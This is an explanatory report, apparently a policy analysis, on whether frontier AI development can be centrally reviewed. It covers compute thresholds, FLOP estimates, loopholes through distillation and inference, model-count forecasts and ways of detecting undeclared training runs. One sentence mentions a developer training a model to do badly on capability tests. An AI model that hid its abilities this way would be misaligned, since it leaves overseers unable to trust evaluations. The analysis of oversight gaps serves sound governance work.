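# Can AI development be centrally reviewed, and can safety criteria be written in advance?

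## What central review of AI development would have to do

Central review of AI development means that one authority, or a small set of bodies that it recognises, examines advanced AI models and can approve, restrict or stop them. Most countries already review medicines this way. A company submits evidence about a drug, and nobody may sell the drug until officials have examined the evidence and given approval. Some politicians, executives and researchers want something similar for AI. In May 2023, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked the US Senate for safety standards, independent audits and a new agency to license the development of advanced systems. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, names senators of both parties who backed similar plans.

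Whether such a system could work depends on whether an authority can carry out the reviews as computing power grows and gets cheaper, and whether anyone can define "safe enough" in writing before the models exist.

### How developers make and release a frontier model

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. Today's frontier models are neural networks, which consist mostly of a very long list of numbers called parameters. The developer starts with random values and feeds the network enormous quantities of text and often images. After each batch, a program adjusts the parameters so that the network predicts the next fragment of text, or token, slightly better. Training takes weeks or months in data centres full of specialised chips.

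The resulting network can continue almost any text but makes a poor assistant, so the developer trains it further on examples of good answers, ratings of its replies, and problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics and programming. This further training produces most of what users notice, including the refusal of dangerous requests. The developer's staff then use the model for a while, both to test it and to get work done, which may include work on the next model.

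Most developers of frontier models sell access and keep the parameters on their own machines, where they can monitor how the model is used and withdraw it. Others publish the parameters, producing an open-weight model that anyone can copy and alter and nobody can recall. Both kinds are updated after release with more training, new tools, or more time to work on a problem. Unlike an approved tablet, which still contains the same molecule six months later, an AI model may by then be a different product under the same name.

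Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For networks that use all their parameters on every token, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per token. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens of text would thus take 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Inference compute is the computing needed each time the finished model is used, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. A thousand-token answer from the same model takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, so the training run uses as much computing as about 30 billion answers. Because training takes far more computing than each use, a stolen or published copy is very valuable to someone who could never have trained the model.

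A model that writes out long reasoning or makes many attempts can solve problems it would fail to solve in a quick reply. What it can do therefore depends on how much compute its user runs it with (inference compute), as well as how much the developer used to train it. Lawmakers have mostly based duties on training compute thresholds.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, such as a set of virology questions or a simulated company network to break into. A high score shows that the model has the ability, but a low score may only mean that the testers failed to bring it out. Hardly anyone in the field disputes that developers should run such tests. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. Of the 51 who replied, 98% agreed that the companies should evaluate models for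 dangerous capabilities, assess risks before deployment and submit to third-party audits. This agreement does not settle which score should keep a model off the market.

### Disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, sort the usual proposals for regulating AI into four types.

| Type | What the rule requires | Does the public get the information? | Does government review or approve? | Does it apply before the model reaches the market? |
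|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers or deployers publish information about a system's performance, training data, design or uses | Yes | No | No |
| Registration | Developers or deployers give a regulator information about qualifying systems, sometimes under threat of a ban or penalty | No | To a limited extent | Yes |
| Licensing | Developers meet set criteria before they build or deploy certain systems | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
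| Auditing | Auditors verify that a system complies with regulations, best practices or standards | No | Yes | No |

They call the sorting approximate, and real proposals mix the types. They cite one 2023 Senate framework as an example of both registration and licensing. Full central review is a form of licensing, but it also needs registration and auditing. An authority must know that a model exists before it can license it, and it would be unwise to accept the developer's claims about what the model does without checking them.

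The types also differ in how much anyone must know about safety before starting. A government could order disclosure or registration without first deciding what a safe model looks like. Auditors need a standard, but it can be as modest as whether the company followed its own published procedures. Licensing requires the most knowledge, because someone must decide what earns a licence. According to Stanford HAI, a licensing regime needs a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria or standards for evaluation before release, which would take months if not years to build.

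### Why review and criteria can fail separately

Central review of AI development would need both authority over every developer and agreed criteria for refusing a model. Suppose scientists agreed that a model fails if, in a controlled trial, novices who use it get measurably further towards a working nerve agent than novices with a search engine. A laboratory could run that trial with harmless stand-ins, but the criterion would have no effect on a model that was trained abroad and never submitted for testing. Criteria would still be necessary if only three companies built frontier models and inspectors had full access to all of them. The inspectors could record what they found, but they would have no basis for blocking a release if nobody could say which findings should lead to a refusal.

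Guha and colleagues divide the question differently, into technical feasibility (whether agreed engineering solutions exist) and institutional feasibility (whether the executive branch has the capacity). Their division does not match the one between carrying out reviews and writing safety criteria. Carrying out reviews includes engineering problems, such as tracing a hidden training run, and a complete safety criterion requires a political choice about how much risk of catastrophe a society should accept.

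Their article also illustrates how a criterion can go wrong. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour about causing a pandemic. The chatbots suggested four candidate pathogens and outlined how one might obtain them. Guha and colleagues then browsed Wikipedia and found substantially similar pointers. Wikipedia would therefore also fail a rule against naming dangerous pathogens. The comparison covers only the chatbots of 2023 and does not show what later models add. It does show that a criterion needs a baseline, which specifies who is being helped and what other sources the model's help is compared with.

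The problems of reviewing AI development centrally and writing safety criteria in advance still affect each other. A criterion that takes ten specialists a month to apply limits an authority to reviewing a few models a year, while an automatic test could cover hundreds but would probably miss more risks.

### The older case against regulating AI in advance

McGinnis (2010), in the law-review essay *Accelerating AI*, argued that a ban on AI research would be far harder to verify than nuclear disarmament, which he thought international institutions were already unable to verify. He was responding to Bill Joy, a former chief technologist of Sun Microsystems who wanted the world to give up technologies that could lead to machines with human-level intelligence. Nuclear weapons require relatively few technologies and a great deal of infrastructure, whereas machine intelligence might come by many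 routes, some still undiscovered, and people could do the research "in a garage" or at institutions no richer than colleges. McGinnis thought a government would struggle to enforce a ban even on its own residents, and that researchers who wanted to comply would also struggle, because nobody can predict which discoveries will advance AI.

This argument was about a ban on research. It applies only in part to the review of finished or nearly finished frontier models, which is a smaller task because the authority would not have to police every line of inquiry.

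McGinnis's separate objection, about criteria, has held up better. He wrote that government lacks both the knowledge to issue clear requirements for a "friendly" AI, meaning one that will not decide on its own to harm people, and a clear definition of the end state. He proposed that panels of computer and cognitive scientists pick safety-minded projects for public money, as the US National Institutes of Health do in medicine. Expert judgement would replace written rules. That works for grants, where a panel may prefer one applicant to another without further explanation. An authority that forbids a company to sell its product has to give reasons that will hold up in court, which is much harder without criteria that the company could have read beforehand.

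*Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2013) collects proposals about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general range of human abilities, including several for central review. One proposal was for boards modelled on those that oversee university research on human subjects, with powers ranging from supervision and funding limits to outright bans. The American judge Richard Posner suggested a federal board to forbid projects that create an undue risk to human survival. Another author drafted a treaty under which states must regulate a line of research once a body of experts finds "a reasonable level of concern". All three proposals leave the standard to the reviewers' judgement.

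In their survey, Sotala and Yampolskiy raised objections to both central review and safety criteria written in advance. Attempts to draw a line between ordinary AI and AGI had failed, they wrote, so a board would not know what it was supposed to review. One country that stayed outside could undo the whole arrangement, and developers who thought the danger overblown might follow only the letter of the rules. They repeated the point that AI research is easier to hide than nuclear weapons work, but added that cutting-edge research tends to need major investment, which even fairly simple surveillance might detect. They generally favoured regulation, mainly because an arms race looked like one of the worst possible outcomes, but said that the most effective approach remained unclear.

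Scherer (2016), a practising lawyer, argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* that AI research is harder to oversee than the great public dangers of the twentieth century. Dangers such as nuclear plants and industrial pollution involved large sites and many workers, so regulators had little trouble learning who was responsible and where. AI research, by contrast, is discreet, because it can go on with little visible infrastructure. It is diffuse, because the people working on one component may live in different countries and have no contract with one another. It is discrete, because people build the parts at different times and places without conscious coordination. It is also opaque, because outsiders may be unable to see how a system works or to spot a dangerous flaw. His example was scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library to which users had made more than 18,000 changes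 by April 2015, some from accounts that gave no location. A country that regulated its own contributors might barely affect such a project, and a firm that disliked the rules could move its work offshore.

Scherer concluded that regulation was possible, though people often cite him only for the difficulties. Scattered individuals could develop AI, but they would not necessarily be the ones to do it, and large companies were already buying up the field. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in 2014. He expected these companies' lead to matter most "if computational power turns out to be a crucial component", since governments and large corporations might then be the only builders of strong AI for many years. He proposed voluntary certification. Makers of certified systems would face limited liability in court, while makers of uncertified ones would pay for any harm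 whether or not they were at fault. This gives firms a reason to seek certification, but it leaves uncertified systems legal, and Scherer granted that rules that apply after the harm may do little against a catastrophe.

Computing power has turned out to be crucial. Frontier training now happens in very large data centres owned by a small number of companies and their suppliers, which is closer to the situation Scherer described than to McGinnis's picture of development in a garage. McGinnis's argument still applies downstream, where people adapt an open-weight model or combine it with other software. Opacity remains a problem even inside the largest and most visible company.

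### Cheaper computing and the number of people to watch

AI development in a garage may only be delayed, however. McGinnis relied on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles every eighteen months to two years, and expected computers to become a million times more powerful within thirty years. His figure fits doubling every eighteen months, which gives twenty doublings and a gain of about 1,050,000 times. Doubling every two years gives fifteen doublings and a gain of about 33,000 times. Small differences in the rate therefore matter a great deal when planning a regulator.

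Central review would become harder as the cost of training a model with a given dangerous ability falls. Suppose, for illustration, that training such a model costs $100 million today and that the cost halves every T years. After t years the cost is $100 million × 2^(−t/T), which reaches $1 million after about thirteen years if T is two years, and in less than seven if T is one. Better chips shorten T, and so do better methods, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability out of fewer operations. An authority would have to watch a few companies and governments when the cost is $100 million, but thousands of firms and universities, along with some criminals, when it is $1 million.

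A central reviewer that keeps reviewing every model with a dangerous ability will have a longer list each year. Reviewing only the current frontier would keep the list short, but models with the ability that caused alarm a decade earlier would no longer be reviewed. Some dangerous uses don't require a frontier model. Guha and colleagues cite a drug-discovery model that, running on a company's own server, generated 40,000 molecules above a chosen level of toxicity in under six hours, including the nerve agent VX. A list of molecules is far from a weapon, but no threshold set for the largest models would have covered that system.

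Cheaper computing also lowers the cost of testing models, and the years between the first dangerous model and cheap copies of it give time to build defences, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. Chips come from a small number of very expensive factories, which Sotala and Yampolskiy report as a possible point of control. But none of this makes inspectors cheaper or helps them find developers who are hiding. So how long central review could last depends on how fast the price of computing falls and whether defences are ready before cheap copies appear.

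### The reviewer's tasks

An authority would have to decide which models need review, based on something it can observe before they are tested, and find the developers who do not come forward. It would have to choose when to review models during training, internal use and successive updates, and hire enough competent people to handle the caseload. Those reviewers would need information that companies guard closely, as well as criteria written early enough for developers to plan around them and good enough to fit models that nobody has yet seen. They would have to test each model against the criteria and, where testing is inconclusive, consider whether a mathematical proof could settle the question. Finally, someone would need the legal power to refuse approval and enough independence to use it against a very large company.

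A failure at one step can waste the work done at the others. Excellent tests don't help if the authority never receives the model, and a complete register of models protects nobody if every model on it passes review. Central review is feasible if a real institution can complete every step for the same model before that model is in use.

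## Deciding which models must be reviewed

A reviewing authority can't test every model to decide which ones need review. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) reports that Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, listed more than a million of them at the end of 2024. The authority needs a sign of possible danger that developers can calculate early, ideally before training starts. Most lawmakers have chosen training compute.

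### Counting the operations

*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) derives the rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter per token. To predict one token, a network with N parameters performs about 2N operations, a multiplication and an addition for each parameter. Working back through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations. The formula leaves out the operations that relate tokens to one another, which are a small share of the total when the model is large and the training texts are short.

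Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ FLOP, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

An outsider can check such a figure against the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at its rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations. At that speed, the example run would need about 200,000 chip-weeks, or 16,000 chips for twelve and a half weeks. It would take longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips can see roughly how much computing a customer used without seeing the data or the model's design.

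This run would exceed the threshold in European law but not the one in American state laws. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk". The model's provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but a later administration revoked the order. California and New York use the same figure in their laws. None of these rules requires a developer to wait for permission. Under central review, the threshold would determine who has to wait, so setting it in the wrong place would have more serious consequences.

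The laws also have to specify which operations count toward the compute total. A recital of the AI Act includes fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and the generation of synthetic training data. Heim and Koessler advised counting only the main training run, because later stages usually added about 1% to its compute, and 14% in the largest language-model case they knew of. That advice is now outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the main run's compute as its example of how a proxy can go wrong, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference compute have both become more important.

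### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk because the two are connected only through a series of loose correlations. More compute tends to lower a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more ability, and more ability tends to bring more risk. In their comparison of possible metrics, they rate compute's correlation with risk as only medium, below that of capability tests.

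They favor compute because it is easy to administer. Developers can estimate it before training, since a run on tens of thousands of chips has to be planned, and using less of it to avoid the law generally produces a weaker model. More compute also costs more money. At 2024 prices, and on optimistic assumptions, they estimate that renting chips for a final run costs about $7 million for 10²⁵ operations and $70 million for 10²⁶, so a threshold at either level leaves out most academics and small firms without a special exemption. They conclude that compute should decide which models get a closer look, and that capability tests should then decide which safeguards a model needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full risk assessment.

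Sara Hooker, who led the research arm of the model developer Cohere, made the best-known case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She questioned whether passing a given amount of compute changes a model's risk at all, and concluded that hard-coded thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" (quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). Many techniques, she noted, make a model much more capable without adding to its training compute, so the thresholds don't account for them. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a policy primer based on her essay, adds that thresholds could draw safety staff away from present-day harms. Cohere has a commercial interest in the matter, but its recommendations are moderate. It proposes thresholds that change over time, additional measures of risk, and clearer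 rules for counting FLOP.

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had misjudged what thresholds are for, since a filter only has to be good enough to help a regulator decide which models to examine. This answers the half of the objection that concerns harmless models caught by the filter, because later tests will clear them and the developer will have lost some time and money. But a dangerous model that the filter misses won't reach those tests. A crude filter is therefore tolerable as long as it errs by catching too much, and whether it does depends on how the compute needed for a dangerous ability changes over time.

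The AI Act provides two ways to correct errors in classifying models by its threshold. A provider whose model is above the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as the number of users or the quality of the training data.

### How quickly a fixed threshold stops catching an ability

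Suppose a worrying ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and better methods cut the compute needed for it by a factor of g each year. A legal threshold of T operations will then cover all new models with the ability for log(C/T) ÷ log(g) years.

| Where the ability first appears | Compute needed falls 3× a year | Falls 6× a year | Falls 16× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 3 times the threshold | 1.0 years | 0.6 years | 0.4 years |
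| At 10 times the threshold | 2.1 years | 1.3 years | 0.8 years |
| At 100 times the threshold | 4.2 years | 2.6 years | 1.7 years |

If an ability first appears in models exactly at the threshold, models below the threshold will have it almost at once, and they won't be reviewed. Even in the slowest case in the table, a tenfold safety margin lasts little more than two years, less time than many legislatures take to pass a law.

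The true rate is very uncertain. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a common estimate of a factor of about 3 per year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, from a study published in 2024. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimated the rate more directly by looking for models that matched an earlier model's ability with less compute. The annual reductions ranged from a factor of 2 to a factor of 400, with a median of about 10, but the paper found few such models and calls the method "quite unreliable". A factor of 16 per year is therefore fast but within the observed range.

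Most of these figures describe training methods only. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that improvements made after the main training run add a further factor of 3 a year. If that is right, the combined improvement is a factor of 9 a year, and the compute needed falls tenfold in just over a year.

Other evidence suggests slower rates. An earlier estimate put the gain at 22,000-fold over ten years, or about 2.7 times a year. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) accounts for about 3,360-fold, or 2.3 times a year, through its own experiments and calculations. At a very small scale, around 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain might be only twentyfold over the decade. Better methods seem to help large training runs much more than small ones, which eases the concern about hobbyists but not the concern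 about thresholds set at 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP. The paper also attributes 72% of the measured gain (on a logarithmic scale) to a single change, the switch from an older type of network to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Heim and Koessler expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but if progress comes mainly from rare large changes, a threshold could work well for several years and then fail within a single year.

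Cheaper chips also make the problem worse, because they let more people afford a given number of operations, even though they don't change what those operations can produce. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that operations per dollar grow about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a threefold yearly gain in efficiency, this divides the cost of a given ability by 3.9 each year, halving it about every six months. At that rate, the $100 million model in the earlier illustration would cost $1 million after about 3.4 years, instead of seven or thirteen.

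Meanwhile, the compute used in the largest training runs has risen about fivefold a year and has probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A fixed compute threshold therefore covers more and more models that are unremarkable for their time, while missing more and more small models with abilities that once alarmed people.

Heim and Koessler accept that this leaves regulators with a dilemma. Lowering the threshold as methods improve would keep covering models with the same abilities, but it would also cover models built by start-ups and universities. Raising it would spare these developers but mean accepting more risk. They add that regulators might be right to raise it if defences improve or if models of a given size turn out to be harmless. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, calls thresholds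 imperfect but necessary and says that policymakers should be able to replace the metric as well as change the number.

In addition to models above a compute threshold, a May 2024 draft of California's Senate Bill 1047 covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10²⁶ operations in 2024. The bill would therefore have kept covering models of that ability even as the compute needed to train them fell. But developers would have had to predict benchmark scores to know whether the law applied to them. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024.

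### Getting more ability without more training

The calculations so far leave out inference compute. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites evidence that using ten times more inference compute on a task often helps as much as using three to ten times more compute in the main training run. His rule of thumb is to add 0.7 of the increase in inference compute to the training compute, with both measured in powers of ten. By this rule, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP (24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8), but the law would still treat it as a 10²⁴ model.

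Pistillo and Villalobos give similar figures with clearer limits. Using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute reduces the training compute needed by a factor of about 100, after which most abilities level off. The gains continue in mathematics and programming, where 100,000 to a million times more inference compute can replace 1,000 to 10,000 times more training. In both subjects, a computer can often check the answer, so a system can make many attempts and keep one that works. Finding a flaw in software is a task of this kind, so the exception matters to a reviewer worried about cyberattacks.

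Extra inference is expensive, and a company serving millions of customers could not afford to multiply the cost of every answer by 10,000. Pistillo and Villalobos think this may make the loophole less attractive. Ord in effect replies that someone could use the extra inference for a handful of important tasks and run the model normally the rest of the time. An attacker who needs only one working exploit could use the model this way.

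Pistillo and Villalobos recommend fixing this by adding inference compute to the total. Ord objects that the same model could then be below the threshold in one use and above it in another, whereas training compute can be measured once for each model. He suggests instead a lower threshold, perhaps 10²⁴, for models trained to make good use of long reasoning. That is workable, though it requires a definition of "trained to make good use" that developers can't easily dispute. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the EU, British and former US federal thresholds and finds that none of them addresses inference.

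Developers can also use inference compute during training, for instance by having a model generate thousands of solutions and training its successor on the best ones. The EU's method of counting training compute should capture much of this, since it includes synthetic data generation. Ord was writing when reports suggested that larger training runs were no longer producing worthwhile gains, and he was unsure where the extra compute would go. Training and inference compute have both kept growing, so training compute is still somewhat informative about a model's ability, but less than it was when the EU and the United States set their thresholds.

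Reusing existing models weakens the link further. In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". Pistillo and Villalobos cite Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned from OpenAI's GPT-4 and ChatGPT and used about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute. They conclude from this and other examples that reuse can reduce the compute needed by a factor of up to about ten. The figure is rough because a student can be ten times smaller than its teacher without being as good, and they acknowledge that the underlying experiments were not designed to measure savings. In one set of results that compared models of equal performance, the best distilled models needed 60% less compute, a reduction by a factor of 2.5.

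They also describe how a company could exploit this by training a teacher above the threshold, never releasing it, and selling a student that falls below the threshold. They propose that whenever a teacher is above the threshold, its student should face the same duties, regardless of the student's own compute. The rule would work well inside one company if the authority knows about the unreleased teacher. It is harder to apply to outsiders who train on a public chatbot's answers, because they may never learn how much compute was used to train the chatbot.

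Ordinary fine-tuning raises the opposite problem, because there is so much of it. Hugging Face alone held more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. Most fine-tuning takes less than 1% of the original compute and changes a model's general abilities very little. Pistillo and Villalobos looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a difference. In a well-known set of training experiments, prediction error fell roughly in proportion to compute to the power −0.15, and a 2% fall was distinguishable from noise. A fall of that size takes 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144 times the compute, or 14.4% more. They round this up to 15% and suggest counting only fine-tuning that exceeds it. This would exempt nearly everyone on Hugging Face, but the threshold is based on general ability and could miss a small amount of training aimed at one dangerous skill.

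### How many models a threshold will catch

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will pass each threshold by 2028. They started from a database of notable models kept by the research institute Epoch AI and assumed that the world's total AI computing would multiply by about 4.1 each year. They assigned 30% to 40% of that computing to training models for release, and divided this share among large and small models in the same proportions as in 2017–2023. They ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives their median results and, for the final year, the range that contained 90% of the runs.

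| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models so far above 10²⁵ FLOP | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 | 103–306 |
| All models so far above 10²⁶ FLOP | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 | 45–148 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest run | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 | 7–35 |

The first two rows are running totals and the last is an annual count, so the difference between them is smaller than it looks. Subtracting each year's median from the next year's gives roughly 48 new models above 10²⁵ in 2028 and 34 above 10²⁶, compared with 15 near the frontier. An authority with a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ would have to review about five times as many new models a year in 2028 as in 2025 (34, up from 7), while the number under a relative threshold would hardly change.

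The relative count stays level because the cut-off rises with the largest run. In the data that Kumar and Manning used, models within a factor of ten of the largest one accounted for about 90% of all training compute in a typical year, regardless of the total. The number of such models therefore depends much more on how many developers lead the market than on how fast compute grows.

These numbers are best read as orders of magnitude. Kumar and Manning tested their method on 2020–2023, and every observed count fell inside their ranges, but they had also used those years to fit it. The database leaves out obscure models, which makes the medians too low. It also includes models available only in China or elsewhere, which a European or American authority would not review. And the forecast ignores modified versions of existing models, which could outnumber the originals many times over.

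A cut-off that rises with the largest training run keeps the caseload steady, but it stops covering older dangerous abilities, and this can happen quickly. Suppose the cut-off is a tenth of the largest run, and the largest run grows fivefold a year. If the compute needed for a given ability also falls threefold a year, the cut-off rises fifteenfold a year relative to that compute. An ability that first appears in the world's largest model would then be available below the cut-off after about ten months. A fixed cut-off that started with the same tenfold margin would cover it for 2.1 years.

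A relative threshold also makes planning harder, since one company's training run can change another company's legal position. Kumar and Manning describe a version that fixes the reference model for three months at a time. Developers would then know the cut-off in advance, as long as somebody publishes an honest figure for the largest run. Heim and Koessler think European law already leans towards a relative threshold. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the most advanced models. They read this as a group that changes over time, so the Commission would have to raise the 10²⁵ figure as the frontier advances.

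### Triggers other than compute

When Newsom vetoed Senate Bill 1047, he asked whether the law should depend on the cost and number of computations or on a system's actual risks. But someone has to assess those risks before they can trigger a review. The possible triggers differ mainly in who can determine, before a model exists, whether it will need review, and in which developers they miss.

| Trigger | Who can work it out, and when | Who escapes |
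|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount of training compute | The developer, before training; a cloud company can check | Efficient, distilled or inference-heavy models |
| Compute relative to the largest run | The developer, if someone publishes the reference figure | Anyone who reproduces last year's abilities |
| Capability test | The developer or an evaluator, once there is a model to test | Models that hide an ability or that nobody submits |
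| Developer's revenue or spending | Accountants, before training | New firms with little revenue; people who adapt open-weight models |
| Closeness to the state of the art | Evaluators, after training | Specialised models; older dangerous abilities |
| Number of users | The provider, after release | Stolen models and those used only inside a company |

Capability tests come closest to measuring what a reviewer wants to know, and the US government has adopted a form of them, a classified benchmark for "covered frontier models". As a first filter, however, they come too late to protect a model from theft during training, and a developer who wants to avoid review can choose favorable tests or train the model to do badly on them. Heim and Koessler advised regulators against using "effective compute", which adjusts training compute to account for better methods, because there is no agreed measure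 of performance to base it on.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI as systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of general tests. This covers gains from reinforcement learning and inference that a compute threshold would miss. They concede that any fixed period causes problems. If progress stalled, hardly any new system would beat last year's best, so very few would be in scope. Specialised systems can also fall outside this definition. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for biology need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, and a tool that is very good at designing proteins may do badly on a general test. Executive Order 14110 had a separate, lower compute threshold for models trained on biological data, and a central reviewer would probably need something similar.

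Triggers based on the developer pick out a company rather than a model. California's law combines the two by placing its heaviest duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. This keeps small firms out, but it also exempts a well-funded start-up that has trained a very capable model and not yet sold much. Senate Bill 1047 would have used a threshold of $100 million for the cost of the training run, which a start-up could not avoid by having low revenue. That threshold would also have missed more capable models over time, and sooner than a compute threshold would, because better methods reduce both the compute and the cost of training, while cheaper chips reduce only the cost.

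A developer-based trigger is simple, but for central review its breadth matters more. Once a company is in scope, the authority can ask about all of its models, including unreleased teacher models, small student models and versions that reason for hours. Most of the loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos describe depend on treating each model separately, so they largely close when one authority can review the whole company. The trigger still doesn't cover work by people who aren't large developers, such as a group that adapts an open-weight model.

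The most workable rule is probably to require review of any model that meets one of three conditions: its training compute exceeds a threshold set low enough to leave a margin, its developer's spending exceeds a set amount, or the authority calls it in because of what it can do. Developers can know in advance whether the first two conditions apply to them. The third covers models that fall below both thresholds, but the authority can use it only if it knows the model exists, which it may not if the developer trained the model without declaring it.

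## Finding developers who do not come forward

To review an undeclared model, an authority first has to learn that someone is training it. Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and former US energy official, argues in *Regulating AI Development* that no authority could do this worldwide. Koonin compares AI with two older dangers by how easily outsiders can detect them.

Building a nuclear weapon takes enrichment plants, reactors and rare materials, which satellites, seismic stations and air samples can detect. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can therefore inspect sites and count stocks, although Iraq, North Korea and Libya all evaded it for a time. Biological weapons need only a good laboratory, but companies that make DNA to order can screen for dangerous sequences, and large trials need animals or people. Koonin finds nothing comparable in AI, where "a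 bedroom (or a bunker) can be a laboratory". Anyone can buy the chips, researchers publish the methods, and a finished model is a file that can be copied in seconds. A data centre that trains a language model differs only in degree from one that forecasts the weather.

Koonin directs this argument at international control. He accepts that a government can make companies within its borders keep records and show them to officials, as long as nobody mistakes this for control of AI development everywhere. The two cases need separate answers because a national authority can compel chip owners, cloud companies and electricity suppliers to report, while an international body can inspect only what states have agreed to open.

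### How large a training run looks from outside

Koonin's example of an undetectable project is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented machines. Training it on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below both the European and the American thresholds. Frontier training uses much more compute. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its rated speed, so a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 28 million chip-hours. At that speed, 100,000 chips would finish the run in twelve days; at 40% of it, they would take a month. At 700 watts each, the chips draw 70 megawatts, not counting cooling.

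In 2024, Girish Sastry and colleagues made a case for governing computing power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* summarises their reasoning that computing power is detectable because large runs need buildings and electricity, excludable because sellers can refuse to supply chips, and quantifiable because operations can be counted. Few companies can make the chips. In 2023, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC dominated the most advanced production, Samsung and Intel were its only rivals, and fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres.

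This answers Koonin well for frontier models but poorly for small ones. He is right, for models of any size, that an official who finds a building full of AI chips still doesn't know whether they are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions with an old one. The proposed methods mostly help either to locate chips or to learn what they are being used for. The table uses the readiness ratings from *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

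| Method | What it can reveal | Readiness | Cost or delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports from cloud companies | Who rented how many chips, and for how long | Possible now; identity checks near-term | Low, since providers keep these records for billing |
| Power and heat observation | That a large computing site exists | Possible now, coarsely | Low where utilities already meter the site |
| Chip registry | Who holds which chips | Near-term | Reporting by makers, sellers and owners |
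| Location checks | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software | Under $1 million over several years |
| Records of training | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Needs research | Rerunning parts of the training |
| Metering built into chips | How many operations a chip has performed | Needs research | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread |
| Inspection | What equipment is in a building | Possible now | Labour-intensive |

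### Cloud companies and electricity suppliers

Within one country, the records of companies that rent out chips are the easiest place to start. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim propose that each provider add up its customers' chip-hours and set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. A customer using H100s would trigger a warning at one tenth of a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold after 2.8 million chip-hours.

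The United States briefly had a related rule, Executive Order 14110, which covered clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second (about 100,000 H100s) and required cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models. The order showed that officials could write and administer such a duty, but nobody tested how complete the reports would be if customers tried to avoid being reported.

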